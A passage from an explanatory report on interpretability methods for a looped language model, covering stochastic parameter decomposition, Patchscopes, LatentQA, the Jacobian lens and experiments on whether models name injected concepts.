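and looks for the few pieces that the network needs on each input. In stochastic parameter decomposition, which Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced in 2025, a small auxiliary network estimates how much each piece matters. Training weakens the unimportant pieces by random amounts and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. It also penalises the use of many pieces.

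This method has a clear advantage for the four-stream model because the six layers have one set of weights, so a piece that detects French is a single object, however many streams and passes supply its input. The method also tests its pieces by intervening on them during training, whereas a sparse autoencoder's loss does not account for what the rest of the network does.

The method still assumes that matrices are the right objects to divide, that rank-one pieces are the right parts, and that each input needs only a few of them. In a looped model, researchers must also choose how often to estimate a piece's importance. Estimating it once per token assumes that the piece matters equally on every pass, while estimating it four times, once for each pass, allows its importance to change. Parameters that don't form an ordinary matrix, such as the decay rates of a state-space layer, need separate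 treatment.

We can use pieces of weights to explain how the model detects French, but not to tell whether the state still contains French after pass 3. In their survey, Shi and colleagues judge both kinds of method on the same scale of evidence, so even if people can label a piece of weights, they still need to test what it does.

### Translating activations into text

Other tools describe activations in words without using a dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* groups the Jacobian lens with two such methods. Patchscopes insert an activation into another prompt that leads the model to describe it, and LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations. None of these methods requires a feature to match one latent, and their descriptions can be more specific than a latent's label.

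These tools rely on assumptions about architecture. Patchscopes need an activation that fits into the model that reads it. The state of the four-stream model is a matrix, so a researcher has to choose one stream, add the streams together or train a new reader. A tool that receives only this state misses the saved keys and values. The Jacobian lens relies on one average linear map working across many texts, and it can identify only concepts that correspond to tokens.

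Averaging also biases the lens towards certain directions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens more readily finds "coherent" features, roughly, directions whose effects persist or grow consistently through the later computation. The lens could therefore miss a feature whose effect depends heavily on context.

A model's failure to name a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. In Wang and Reid's tests of verbal report, Huginn named redirected versions of its own concepts about 98% of the time, but it never named a concept that the researchers had added from outside (0 of 97 trials). Ouro, which is trained to predict a token on every pass, could name added concepts. The models differed in this ability even though interventions could steer existing concepts in both.
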